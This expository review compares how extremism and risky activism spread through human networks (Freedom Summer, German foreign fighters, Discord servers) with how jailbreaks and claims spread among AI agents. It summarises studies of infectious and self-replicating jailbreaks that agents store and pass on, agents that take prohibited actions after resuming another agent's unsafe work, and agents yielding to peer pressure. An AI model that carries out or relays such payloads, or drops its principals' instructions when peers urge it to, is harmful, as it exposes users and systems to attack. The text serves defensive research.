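Discord is a chat platform made up of separate communities called servers. *Mapping the Young Far-Right*, a study presented in August 2026, examined 12.7 million messages on 72 interconnected servers to see how topics moved between them. Servers that connected otherwise distant communities amplified talk about gaming and anime but held back sensitive political topics, which spread mainly through tightly clustered servers.

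This matches the prediction that long ties help spread easy things and clusters help spread risky ones, and the study presents it as support for complex contagion. The exception was conversations about minorities, a topic hardly less sensitive than politics. The bridging servers started these, presumably to appeal to the white supremacist views common across the network.

The study also suggests that bridging servers try to keep a broad audience. If so, their moderators and regular members might avoid divisive politics no matter how many other servers were discussing it. We could distinguish this from a need for reinforcement only if we knew whether a server became more likely to take up a political topic when a second or third neighbouring server did. The study tracks topics of conversation, so it can't show how many users changed their beliefs.

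### When social ties matter

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, has funded studies of radicalization since 2012. In *The Role of Social Networks in Facilitating and Preventing Domestic Radicalization*, Aryaeinejad and Scherer (2024) review what these studies found about social ties. Because the findings vary so much, Aryaeinejad and Scherer recommend asking when ties influence radicalization, rather than whether they do.

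Some of the studies point to strong peer influence. One examined 135 people who had adopted jihadist ideologies in the United States. Of the 80 who radicalized before 2010, 61 did so through personal contacts, and people generally began to talk of committing violence after becoming immersed in a radical peer group. Another study found that leaving was harder for people in close-knit extremist groups that included a friend, relative or partner. Most "lone wolf" terrorists also had some connection to like-minded people. But in 36 interviews with former extremists and extremists' friends and relatives, few people cited radical beliefs in the family as a reason for radicalizing. Relatives who tried to stop someone from radicalizing often failed.

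Immersion in a group of peers is consistent with reinforcement, but a single recruiter could also have introduced the newcomer to everyone else, or the newcomer may have already been drawn to violence and sought out the group. The studies can't separate these possibilities because, as Aryaeinejad and Scherer point out, none compared people who radicalized with people with similar social networks who did not. Without that comparison, we know how many extremists had radical friends but not how likely someone with one or two radical friends is to become an extremist. Several of the projects also drew on PIRUS, so they are not fully independent of Youngblood's evidence.

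Extremist belief seems to spread partly through personal contact, and organized groups probably help it spread. None of these studies separates the effect of a second radicalized contact from that of the first, so it remains unclear whether a person needs several such contacts to adopt the belief. Records of the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign come closer to separating these effects for risky action, because they include applicants who withdrew. With AI agents, a researcher can directly set the number of peers who urge a claim.

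## Volunteers for Freedom Summer, 1964

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from other states, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. *Freedom Summer* (McAdam, 1990) recounts that attackers murdered three participants within ten days. By the end of the summer, another had died and hundreds had lived through beatings, bombings or arrest.

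The case of the Freedom Summer volunteers is about how people who already believe in a cause come to do something dangerous for it. The volunteers were not extremists, and their case isn't evidence of how extremist beliefs spread.

### Those who went and those who withdrew

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went to Mississippi with those of 241 "no-shows" (about a quarter of the total) who withdrew after being accepted. On the form, applicants listed people they wanted to keep informed about the summer, and McAdam used these names to trace ties between applicants. Applicants filled in the forms beforehand, so the ties can't be friendships that volunteers formed in Mississippi.

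Participants belonged to more organizations than the no-shows and had done more civil rights work before the summer. They also had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam writes in *Freedom Summer* that participants were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows, but that their close ties to the project left them better placed to act on their commitment (quoted in Milan, 2017, *Activism and social linkages*).

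Commitment can still matter. Hardly anyone would have applied to spend a summer in Mississippi without strong views on civil rights, so commitment probably varied much less among applicants than among students in general. It may have largely determined who applied, while ties and experience influenced who went. In McAdam's model, strong identification with a movement's values disposes a person to take part, and a history of activism and a supportive network then pull them in.

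Participants had more ties to other participants than applicants who withdrew did, which fits complex contagion. But the same difference would appear if each friend influenced an applicant independently, so it doesn't show reinforcement. To distinguish the two, we would need to know how often applicants with no, one, two or three participating friends went. Friends may also have decided together, or withdrawn for the same reason, such as a summer job on the same campus. McAdam could observe who withdrew, but friends weren't assigned to applicants at random, so the comparison doesn't separate their influence from shared circumstances.

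McAdam found that about a third of the volunteers were not embedded in networks of this kind, which rules out a strict threshold of two participating friends for the whole group. The effect of networks also varied by campus. An applicant's position in the network of campus organizations helped predict who went from the University of Wisconsin, even after accounting for personal background, but not from Berkeley.

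### When a tie leads to action

Sociologists once expected protest to attract isolated people. In 1971 McAdam, then active in the movement against the Vietnam War, took a course in abnormal psychology and was taught that activism like his came from personal pathology and social disorganization. *Beyond Structural Analysis* (McAdam 2001) lists more than a dozen later studies in which people with ties to a movement were more likely to join than isolated people were.

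McAdam nevertheless thinks that ties alone explain little. They can't account for the first people to join a movement, who have no participating friends to follow. Most studies also leave out people who had a friend in the movement but did not join. Some of them may have stayed out because someone else they cared about objected.

In *Specifying the Relationship between Social Ties and Activism* (1993), McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen proposed four conditions for joining a movement. Someone has to make a specific attempt to recruit the person. The person has to connect the movement with an identity that matters to them, such as being a Christian or a socialist. The people who normally sustain that identity have to support the connection, and people who sustain the person's other important identities must not strongly oppose it.

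For example, a student who sees herself as a committed Christian hears about the Mississippi project from a friend at church. The friend argues that going is what a Christian should do, and the minister agrees. If her parents don't object strongly, all four conditions hold. If they tell her that a good daughter would not frighten her family this way, the fourth condition fails, even though she has as many participating friends as before.

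McAdam and Paulsen concluded that earlier ties encourage activism only when they strengthen an identity and help link it to the movement. So an acquaintance who is going to Mississippi but doesn't affect how the student sees herself should have little effect. But one person may be enough. McAdam writes that recruitment is far more likely to succeed when a single, very important contact asks someone to take part, connects the request with that person's identity and offers support. Because all the reinforcement can come from one source, this doesn't quite fit Centola and Macy's definition of complex contagion.

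### The cost of the act and the pull of refusal

Freedom Summer suggests two influences that an adoption curve leaves out: the cost of the act and contacts who oppose it.

McAdam distinguishes low-risk, low-cost activism from high-risk, high-cost activism. Signing a petition usually takes a minute and puts nobody in danger, so a single request may be enough. Going to Mississippi took a summer and could be fatal. The same person, with the same friends, might therefore have a threshold of one for signing the petition and several for going to Mississippi.

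People who join a risky action can make others more willing to join by reducing the danger or by making it easier to accept. In Granovetter's riot, each additional rioter makes arrest less likely for the others, so the size of the whole crowd matters, including strangers. In Mississippi, an additional volunteer probably did little to make the others safer, but could make the danger easier to accept, though only for people who knew that volunteer. The network's structure should matter much more in Mississippi than in the riot.

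A simple calculation shows how opposition and the burden of joining can change the outcome. Suppose a student has ten contacts and joins if support minus opposition is greater than the burden of joining, set at 1.5. A friend who is going adds 1, and a very close friend who is going adds 2. A parent who objects subtracts 2, and contacts who say nothing have no effect. These weights are invented, but the table shows how the rule differs from the two kinds of threshold discussed earlier.

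| The student's contacts | Support minus opposition | Threshold of two adopters | Threshold of half of contacts | Support must exceed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends going, eight silent | 2 | Joins | Stays | Joins |
| Two friends going, one parent objecting, seven silent | 0 | Joins | Stays | Stays |
| One very close friend going, nine silent | 2 | Stays | Stays | Joins |
| Five friends going, two parents objecting, three silent | 1 | Joins | Joins | Stays |

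None of the four students joins if the cost rises to 3, and all but the second join if it falls to 0.5. A researcher who recorded only the number of participating friends would see that one student with two such friends joined and another didn't, and might attribute the difference to chance.

A fractional threshold accounts for contacts who haven't adopted, but it treats someone who has never heard of the project the same as a parent who forbids it. This difference matters in a tightly knit group. When a friend who objected changes sides, the student loses an opponent and gains a supporter, so the balance moves by 2 rather than 1, and adoption can speed up within the group. Until then, the same close ties expose each member to several people who refuse, which makes the group harder to enter from outside.

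Differences in risk may also explain why later protests have spread differently. *Black Networks Matter*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, found that Black people mobilized one another through social media and spurred non-Black friends to protest by sharing their own encounters with racism. The study contrasts this with research on the civil rights movement, which emphasized strong ties between people of the same race who were already in the movement, and suggests that mobilizing networks have changed in the social media era. But attending a march near home in 2020 was usually much less dangerous than spending the summer of 1964 in Mississippi, and weaker ties might have been enough for such a march in any era.

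### German fighters in Syria and Iraq

People who take up violence also risk a great deal, and they are often recruited through existing circles of friends and relatives. About 700 people left Germany for Syria and Iraq between early 2012 and late 2015, many of them to join the Islamic State or other jihadist groups. *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds, 2016) profiles 99 of them and maps their connections in Germany before they left.

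Reynolds found that recruitment happened mainly through personal connections within a nationwide "Salafist scene", a politically active network of people who followed a strict form of Islam. Verifiable cases of radicalization purely over the internet were rare. Of the 99 fighters, 20 had no known connection to the network, and Reynolds examined them separately for signs of online radicalization.

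*Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds and Hafez, 2019) tested whether poor integration into German society, radicalization through social media, or recruitment through social networks explained why Germans went to fight in Syria and Iraq. Reynolds and Hafez found modest support for poor integration and very little for social media, and concluded that ties between people largely drove the departures.

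This is good evidence that recruitment was clustered, but clusters can form in several ways. One is reinforcement, in which a person leaves only after several friends have decided to. Another is what social movement researchers call bloc recruitment, in which an existing group joins as a unit. If five friends decide together in one evening, there is no sequence of exposures from which to estimate a threshold. A preacher who persuades ten people one at a time would also leave a cluster of ten fighters who know the same person, though each needed only one source. Reynolds mapped ties between fighters separately from their links to recruiters, supporters and leaders of the scene, which at least makes the preacher's role visible. To tell these explanations apart, we would also need to know who decided first and who spoke to whom.

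The profiles cover about one in seven of those who left. Police and journalists probably find it easier to document members of a known group than someone who leaves alone, so the sample may overstate how connected the fighters were. The profiles also include no equivalent of the Freedom Summer no-shows, so they can't show whether members of the scene who stayed in Germany had fewer friends among the fighters or more relatives who objected.

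### What would have to hold for an AI agent

Nobody can beat or jail an AI agent, so risk can deter it only if it takes some other consequence into account. It might expect its principals to shut it down, or it might treat breaking an instruction as bad in itself. To test whether such a prospect changes what an agent does, an experimenter could have the same peers urge two equally easy actions, and tell the agent that one of them is likely to get it removed from the task. If the agent needs more peers to persuade it to take that action, risk raises its threshold, as it seems to for people. If the number stays the same, we have less reason to expect agents to need more support for a risky action than for a harmless one.

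The no-shows believed in the project about as strongly as the volunteers did but stayed home, so agreement and action need separate measurements. An agent may likewise accept its peers' claim that a rule is unjust and still obey the rule. Experiments in which agents only answer questions could therefore overestimate how easily peers can subvert them.

Friendships matter to people partly because they last. A student who let down a close friend in June would still have to face that friend in September. An agent that starts each task with no memory of its peers meets them all as strangers and has no such future to consider. Ties between agents could work more like human ones if agents remembered one another and met repeatedly under stable names. Some agents took risks for peers in the July 2026 incident, but that alone doesn't show that they were attached to those peers, since a model trained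 on human writing might help a stranger who asked in the right way. A better test would compare how an agent responds to the same request from a peer that had helped it on earlier tasks and from one it had never met.

McAdam and Paulsen's account also requires an identity that others help to sustain. McAdam argues that people generally conform to the wishes of those whose approval matters most to that identity. An agent's nearest equivalent is a role, such as reviewing code for security flaws, that its principals assign and other agents expect it to keep. This role could protect the agent, because any request to ignore a flaw would conflict with it. But an attacker might try to exploit the role by arguing, for example, that a conscientious reviewer would copy the confidential files to check them properly.

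An agent's principals may be its closest equivalent to parents who object. Their instructions usually stay in the agent's context throughout the task, while peers come and go, so even an agent surrounded by subverted peers has one contact that opposes them. Peers who openly refuse could add to that opposition. An experimenter can measure their effect by having, for example, three peers urge an action in every run while the others either refuse or say nothing. If the agent is less likely to act when the others refuse than when they say nothing, the number of subverted peers is not enough to predict what it will do.

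## Jailbreaks that pass from agent to agent in one contact

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore the limits its developer trained into it. An infectious jailbreak also makes the agent pass the input on, so that the next agent ignores its limits too. Researchers can start such outbreaks in simulations, where they know which agents were exposed to which others. The results are the best evidence that subversion can spread as a simple contagion.

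*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated populations of agents that chat about pictures. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images, and each had a short chat history and an album of pictures. In every round, the agents split into random pairs. One agent in each pair, the questioner, picked a picture from its album and asked the other about it. The picture then entered the other agent's album. Albums had a fixed size, so each new picture pushed out the oldest.

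The attacker put a manipulated picture in one agent's album. An agent that held this picture tended to choose it, produce a harmful sentence and pass the picture to another agent. In populations of 256 agents, about 90% had produced the harmful sentence at least once by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round, with an input that didn't spread, would have reached only an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

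Gu and colleagues also ran a simulation with a million agents, and nearly all of them were jailbroken within 27 to 31 rounds. One caption in the paper gives the number of agents jailbroken at the start as one, but the description of the simulation gives 1,024, a number chosen to save computing time. Starting with one agent would have taken more rounds, and the paper's equation can be used to estimate how many.

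### Infection and recovery rates

Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture. A population of N agents forms N/2 pairs per round. In any pair, the questioner is a carrier and the other agent is not with probability c(1 − c), and the picture then takes hold with probability β. New infections therefore add βc(1 − c)/2 to the share of carriers each round. If each carrier also loses the picture with probability γ per round, the share changes at the rate

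dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)c. The outbreak grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. The factor of 2 is there because a carrier is the questioner in only half of its chats. A carrier infects β/2 others per round for an average of 1/γ rounds, so the reproduction number R₀ is β/(2γ).

If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R₀ is 4. The share of carriers at first grows at a rate of about 0.3 per round, doubling every 2.3 rounds, and levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. Starting from one carrier among a million agents, it takes about 54 rounds to reach 700,000 carriers. In a population of a billion, reaching the same share takes only 23 more rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population. Starting the million-agent simulation from one agent instead of 1,024 would likewise add about 23 rounds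 at these rates, or 14 if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers.

Replacing c with c² in the infection term gives a simple model of a contagion that needs two carriers to infect an agent. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, such a contagion would never grow, however many agents carried it at the start. With γ halved, it would grow only if about 15% of the agents were carriers at the start. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted a model with an adjustable exponent of this kind to alarm spreading through a simulated evacuation, and the exponent did not improve the fit.

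### A cure that spreads the same way

Gu and colleagues pointed out that a defence will end an outbreak if it keeps β at or below 2γ, but they left open how to build one. With β at 0.8, carriers would have to recover within two and a half rounds on average.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, achieved this with a second contagion. A few defended agents check their own chats for harmful output and, when they find some, produce a harmless picture that other agents choose over the infectious one. Agents pass this cure along as they did the infectious picture, and it protects them for as long as it stays in their albums.

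In the same chat environment, with four of the 128 agents defended, between 0% and 3% of agents were behaving harmfully by round 50, compared with at least 94% without the defence. But most agents were infected before the cure reached them. Between 55% and 78% were infected at the peak of the outbreak, and between 84% and 92% had been infected at some point by round 32. Defending 16 agents lowered the peak to about 40%. If an agent's first harmful act can't be undone, as when it deletes files, a cure that spreads behind the infection is much less useful than it would seem from the round-50 results.

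The cure succeeds when it converts carriers faster than the jailbreak converts cured agents back. When Wu and colleagues let an attacker develop a new infectious picture from the cure, that picture caused a second, much smaller outbreak. They tested the defence in a single environment with the same early model, and warn that it would need to be adapted for agents that work differently.

### Why one exposure is enough

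As in Centola's health-forum experiment, spread from a single seed rules out a strict threshold of two sources. Centola and Macy's reasons for complex contagion, such as credibility and legitimacy, concern people who are deciding whether to go along with others. A jailbreak bypasses that decision because a model takes in its principals' instructions and everything else it reads as one stream, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey. An input that works on the model doesn't need support from other agents.

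Whether a jailbreak works depends on how well the input matches the model. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues also tried ordinary written instructions and pictures with instructions printed on them, and neither infected a single agent. To infect a population that mixed two models, they had to design the picture for both.

An agent can also pick up harmful behaviour from work that another agent has left unfinished. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in which they could take a prohibited action. On the normal versions, agents from four model set-ups took it in 0–5% of cases. When they resumed a task after someone else's unsafe steps, they took it in 40–95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more than when they were directly asked to pursue the same harmful aim. One exposure was often enough here too. However, the unsafe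 steps appeared as the agent's own earlier work, which probably carries more authority than a message from a peer. The study did not test whether the agents would then subvert others.

Jailbroken agents seem much less contagious when they only produce harmful talk. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) jailbroke five of six agents and let all six exchange messages. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the five averaged 0.92 and the remaining agent stayed at about 0.10. Statements of prejudice from a single attacker also had almost no effect on the others. The attackers' messages contained harmful content but nothing designed to jailbreak the reader, and a model trained to refuse such content recognized it even when five peers produced it.

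### Messages that copy themselves

Text can also infect agents, by instructing each one to repeat it to the next. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start in each town. The infection reached every agent after about five turns in the smallest town and eleven in the largest. It grew nearly exponentially at first and slowed as uninfected agents ran out.

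These outbreaks depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important it had rated them. If the infectious message didn't stay among the three, the outbreak died out after three turns. In the equation above, forgetting counts as recovery, so an agent that forgets quickly has a high γ.

Lee and Tiwari also tested teams in which agents work one after another. The self-copying message succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents saw everything, because the message stopped spreading if one agent failed to copy it. Labelling each message with its sender's name reduced the success rate by only 5%, which suggests that agents often obeyed the message even when they could see it came from a peer. Combining the labels with certain other defences stopped all or nearly all of the attacks,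 but Lee and Tiwari had written the attacks by hand and expected automated methods to produce stronger ones.

Morris II, another self-replicating attack from 2024, targeted email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when they wrote new messages, which carried the attack to the next inbox.

### Deployed agents and newer models

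All of this early work used simplified agents and older models. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran it unmodified on a private network with five models from different developers. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the payload in its permanent settings, carried out the harmful command after a restart and passed the payload on in a later conversation.

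Across 2,250 trials, 63% of the attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% with the most resistant model to 84% with the least resistant. No agent removed the payload by itself in five restarts, so people had to remove it. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful command but still passed the payload on, so watching for harmful actions would miss them.

The infected agent could try up to three times, which allows a rough test of the formula for independent exposures, 1 − (1 − p)^m, with m = 3.

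| Model | After one attempt | After three, if attempts were independent | After up to three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 86% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 84% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 53% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition can wear down a model's defences, but all five measured rates are lower than independent attempts would give. One reason may be that the trials combined easy and hard attacks. If half the attacks always succeeded and half never did, the rate would be 50% after one attempt and 50% after three. Combining them could also hide some reinforcement within each type of attack. The three attempts also came from the same agent, so they count as one source. Testing for complex contagion would require a second infected agent to make the second attempt.

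A single contact could also last up to eight turns of conversation, but it needed only one infected peer.

Zhang and colleagues then followed chains of up to five agents beyond the first. When agents had to write out the payload themselves, it became vaguer with each copy and survived 74% of hops. Fixed copies, such as a file that every agent could download, survived 86% or 96%, depending on the form of the attack. At these rates, a rewritten payload has a 22% chance of surviving five hops, and a fixed copy has a 47% or 82% chance. A long path therefore gives some protection against payloads that agents rewrite, but much less against fixed copies.

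Zhang and colleagues used the success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle. At a 63% success rate, an infected agent would at first infect about three others per cycle. If people cleaned up 5% of the infected agents each cycle, at least 95% of the population would be infected in the long run. Cleaning up half each cycle would still leave 37–58% infected, but would end the outbreak if agents had one contact per cycle instead of five. The projection assumes that agents mix freely and that their owners don't change the settings in response. Running agents in OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, blocked the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the team examined had the necessary controls switched on.

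A jailbreak can spread between agents that don't exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated, but their users sent each other reports and other files, forming a network that no developer had designed. An assistant that read an infected file could remember the payload and put it into the next file it wrote. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from 2026, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants in the larger groups, through chains of up to eight hops. The attacker ran an outside service that restored the payload to its original form at each hop, so it did not degrade as rewritten messages do. Blocking the assistants' access to outside services would prevent this restoration.

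### Chains, stars and dense teams

*Agent Smith* pairs agents at random, which makes the population well mixed, so it can't show the effect of a fixed layout. *NetSafe* compared five layouts, each with six agents, one of which, the attacker, gave wrong answers and argued for them. The agents discussed questions for ten turns, seeing only their contacts' answers and reasons. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents on the first and last turns. The attacker's positions follow from centrality scores that Yu and colleagues report.

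| Layout | Attacker's position | Attacker's contacts | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 1 | 93% → 84% | 87% → 84% |
| Ring | Any | 2 | 94% → 78% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | Top | 2 | 94% → 75% | 88% → 83% |
| Star, with outer agents also joined in a ring | Hub | 5 | 95% → 67% | 87% → 85% |
| Everyone connected | Any | 5 | 94% → 80% | 87% → 86% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected layouts are less safe. The table doesn't really support this, because the fully connected group did better on facts than every layout except the chain, and did best on maths. The attacker's position also differed between the chain and the star, so that it could speak to only one agent from the end of the chain but to all five from the hub of the star.

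*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) separated the two by moving the attacker within a star of six agents. We can compare its results with a simple contagion in which each tie has a single 74% chance of transmission, the success rate Zhang and colleagues measured for rewritten messages.

| Attacker's position | Share of other agents a simple contagion would reach | Attack success, measured |
|---|---|---|
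| Hub of a star | 74% | 65% |
| Outer agent of a star | 59% | 24% |
| Anywhere in a fully connected group | Nearly 100% | 33% |

The exact percentages aren't comparable, but their order is informative. A fully connected group has all the ties of a star and ten more, and extra ties can only help a simple contagion. Yet the attack was only half as successful there as from the hub of a star, most likely because agents in the connected group also heard from four honest peers, while the outer agents of the star heard only from the attacker. These experiments therefore probably measured persuasion, in which honest peers weaken the attacker's influence, as they would with claims that need several endorsers. Honest peers don't offer this protection against a jailbreak that works in one contact, so the fully connected group should be the most dangerous layout.

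Isolating the hub of a star can also stop an attack from spreading. *BlindGuard* (2025), a study of a system that detects and isolates compromised agents, describes a case in which the system isolated a harmless hub by mistake. This still contained the attack, because the outer agents had no ties to one another. A developer who can protect only one agent in a star should protect the hub, since every path between the others goes through it.

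*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams of agents completed harmful tasks, and no layout was safest for every task. On one set of computer tasks, chains completed the harmful task in 15.9% of cases, fully connected teams in 13.6%, stars in 9.1% and a single agent in 4.5%. On a set of browser tasks, fully connected teams had the lowest rate, lower even than a single agent. These rates reflect many causes, such as whether the agent that plans the work sees enough of the task to refuse it, and they don't measure spread between agents.

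The actual connections between agents may also differ from those the developer intended. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined public systems for testing agents, which are supposed to keep separate runs isolated. In one widely used set-up, two runs in separate containers shared a network by default, and a program in one could read data from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network access closed the path. One such connection is enough for an infectious jailbreak to enter a group that its developer believed was isolated.

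## How many peers it takes for an AI agent to accept a claim

A jailbreak bypasses an agent's judgment, so one copy can be enough to compromise it, but an agent that considers what its peers tell it may have to hear a claim from several of them before accepting it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how many peers this takes, then simulated how a claim spreads among agents that respond this way.

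### Ten peers and a weather forecast

In each trial, a language model played a person with a given character and read a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The claim was morally neutral, and the model had no way to verify it. The model also read that k of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not given an opinion. It then had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

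Banerjee and Moghaddas read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words instead of counting its answers over many trials. They did this for every k from 0 to 10 to get the whole adoption curve. They defined the threshold as the number of peers at which the chance of adoption reaches 50%, and drew a line between neighbouring points to estimate thresholds that fell between whole numbers.

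Only k changes from one point on the curve to the next, which rules out the hidden differences that make the data on extremists hard to interpret.

The curves were S-shaped in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and less plausible claims needed more support. Claims about the next morning's commute into Boston gave similar results. The table shows some of the thresholds, in peers out of ten.

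| Model and claims | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: 22°C, 35°C or 45°C | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen: commute of 35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

Mistral would therefore probably accept that Boston was about to reach 45°C, but only if all ten peers had accepted it.

The threshold also depended on who the peers were. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature after three endorsements if the peers were professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Mistral rejected even plausible claims from the rumour-spreaders, no matter how many there were.

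The agent's own character had the strongest effect. With Qwen, credulous agents adopted both plausible and implausible claims after a single peer. Skeptical and "hardened" agents never adopted either. Only agents with the standard, trusting character needed more peers for a less plausible claim.

Adding one sentence to the prompt could also change the threshold. Agents that had read about a record heat wave or a cold snap needed more peers to accept a forecast of 22°C. For Mistral, describing the source as reliable rather than unreliable lowered the threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

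Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that all these factors act through one quantity, the coherence between the claim and what the agent already believes. A single statistical component accounted for 98% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds, and adding up the effects of claim, source and character accounted for 92%. Effects that add up will produce a single component in this analysis, so the two figures are not independent evidence. The effects of three separate causes can also add up without acting through one quantity inside the model.

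### Peers as evidence

An S-shaped curve indicates reinforcement, but an agent can produce one without any urge to conform if it treats each peer as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the odds in favour of the claim each time. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 27, a probability of about 4%, and each endorsement triples them. The table compares this agent with one that has an independent 10% chance of adopting the claim from each peer.

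| Endorsing peers | Each peer triples the odds | Each peer is an independent 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 75% | 34% |
| 5 | 90% | 41% |

The first agent has a threshold of three and shows clear reinforcement, even though it only adds up evidence. On this reading, the agent needs 3 meteorologists but 9.4 rumour-spreaders because each meteorologist's endorsement counts as stronger evidence. If a meteorologist triples the odds, a rumour-spreader multiplies them by about 1.4.

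Such reasoning goes wrong when the peers are not independent. If ten agents run on the same model and have all read the same false message, their agreement is little more evidence than one agent's opinion. The prompt didn't explain how the peers had reached their views, so the experiment can't show whether the models would take this into account.

The instructions may also have shaped the curve. The standard character description included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which practically describes a threshold, so the experiment may partly have measured how well the models follow that instruction. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) also reports S-shaped responses, in Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, so the shape is probably not peculiar to this prompt.

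### Thirty agents in a ring

Banerjee and Moghaddas next gave each of 30 agents six contacts, arranging the network either as a clustered ring or at random. In the ring, 60% of the pairs among an agent's contacts were connected. The figure was still 20% in the random network because six contacts are a large share of such a small group.

Three or four agents believed the claim at the start. In each of up to 15 rounds, every undecided agent read how many of its peers believed the claim and adopted it with the probability the model gave. Believers never changed their minds. The simulation converted each agent's count of believing contacts to a number out of ten, so the threshold was by design a share of contacts. For example, an agent with three believers among its six contacts read that five of its ten peers had accepted the claim.

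The claim spread further in the clustered networks in all three versions of the experiment, each with 100 runs per layout.

| Model and claim | Average final share of believers, clustered | Average final share of believers, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commute | 62% | 48% |

Individual runs varied a lot. If we drew one run on a clustered network and one on a random network from the first experiment, the claim would spread further in the clustered network about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. In the other two experiments, the figure was about 60%.

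Banerjee and Moghaddas also chose a moderately implausible claim, a temperature of 36°C, for the clustering test. In separate runs on networks with hubs, plausible temperatures spread to nearly every agent and very implausible ones to few. In between, the same claim sometimes spread through the group and sometimes stalled. Clustering could have changed little if nearly every agent had accepted the claim, or nearly every agent had rejected it, regardless of the layout.

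They explain the result using Wan and colleagues' finding that clustering helps if adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it.

### A test that favoured random ties

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that clustering can also hinder adoption among agents. The paper introduces REFLEX, a benchmark that repeats 30 classic human experiments with AI agents in place of the people. One is based on Centola's health-forum study and runs for four rounds with 16 agents, two of whom start as adopters. Each agent has four contacts.

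In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, four more agents adopted the behaviour in the clustered network and seven more in the random one. The clustered network led by four to three after the first round, but then the spread there stopped. The adopters' contacts overlapped so much that only eight agents heard of the behaviour, and the four who could have passed it to the rest of the network declined it. In the random network, all 14 heard of it. In each network, half of the agents who heard of the behaviour adopted it, so the random network had more adopters because the behaviour reached more agents there.

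This fits the earlier formula, by which clustering helps agents with four contacts only if a single contact succeeds less than 33% of the time. Here half of the agents who heard the claim adopted it. Some had probably heard it from more than one contact, so the rate for a single contact may have been lower. But clustering didn't raise the share who adopted it, which suggests that a second contact added little. By contrast, the trusting agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas hardly ever adopted without reinforcement.

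Zheng and colleagues repeated the task five times with each of eight models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Clustered networks did better than random ones in 10 of the 40 comparisons, worse in 16, and the same in 14. This is weak evidence that random networks were better, and it shows no sign of the advantage for clustering that Centola found in people. The benchmark doesn't measure adoption curves, so we can't check directly whether one contact was often sufficient for these models.

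The models seem to be better at predicting the human results of such experiments than at reproducing them as agents. On a scale from −1 (always the wrong direction) to 1 (always the right one), they averaged 0.60 when asked to predict the results of seven experiments on networks and communication, but only 0.01 when they acted out the experiments. Rephrasing the agents' general instructions also moved one model's score for all 30 experiments from 0.45 to as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.59.

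### Consensus that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve to find out whether agents would give up a claim they had accepted. They told the agent that it currently believed the claim, that k of its ten peers still accepted it, and that the others had dropped it. The agent then had to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON.

They used both curves in a new simulation and added committed agents, which never stopped believing the claim. They raised the share of committed agents in steps from zero to 40% of the group and then lowered it back to zero. The claim took over only once the share was large enough, but the whole group then kept believing it as the share fell, even when no committed agents remained.

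This lock-in made the most difference for implausible claims. A plausible claim needed few committed agents to take over, so the group behaved much the same when committed agents were added as when they were removed. A forecast of 45°C needed many, but once everyone had accepted it, almost no agents abandoned it. If deployed agents behave like this, removing the agents that spread a false claim will not correct the others.

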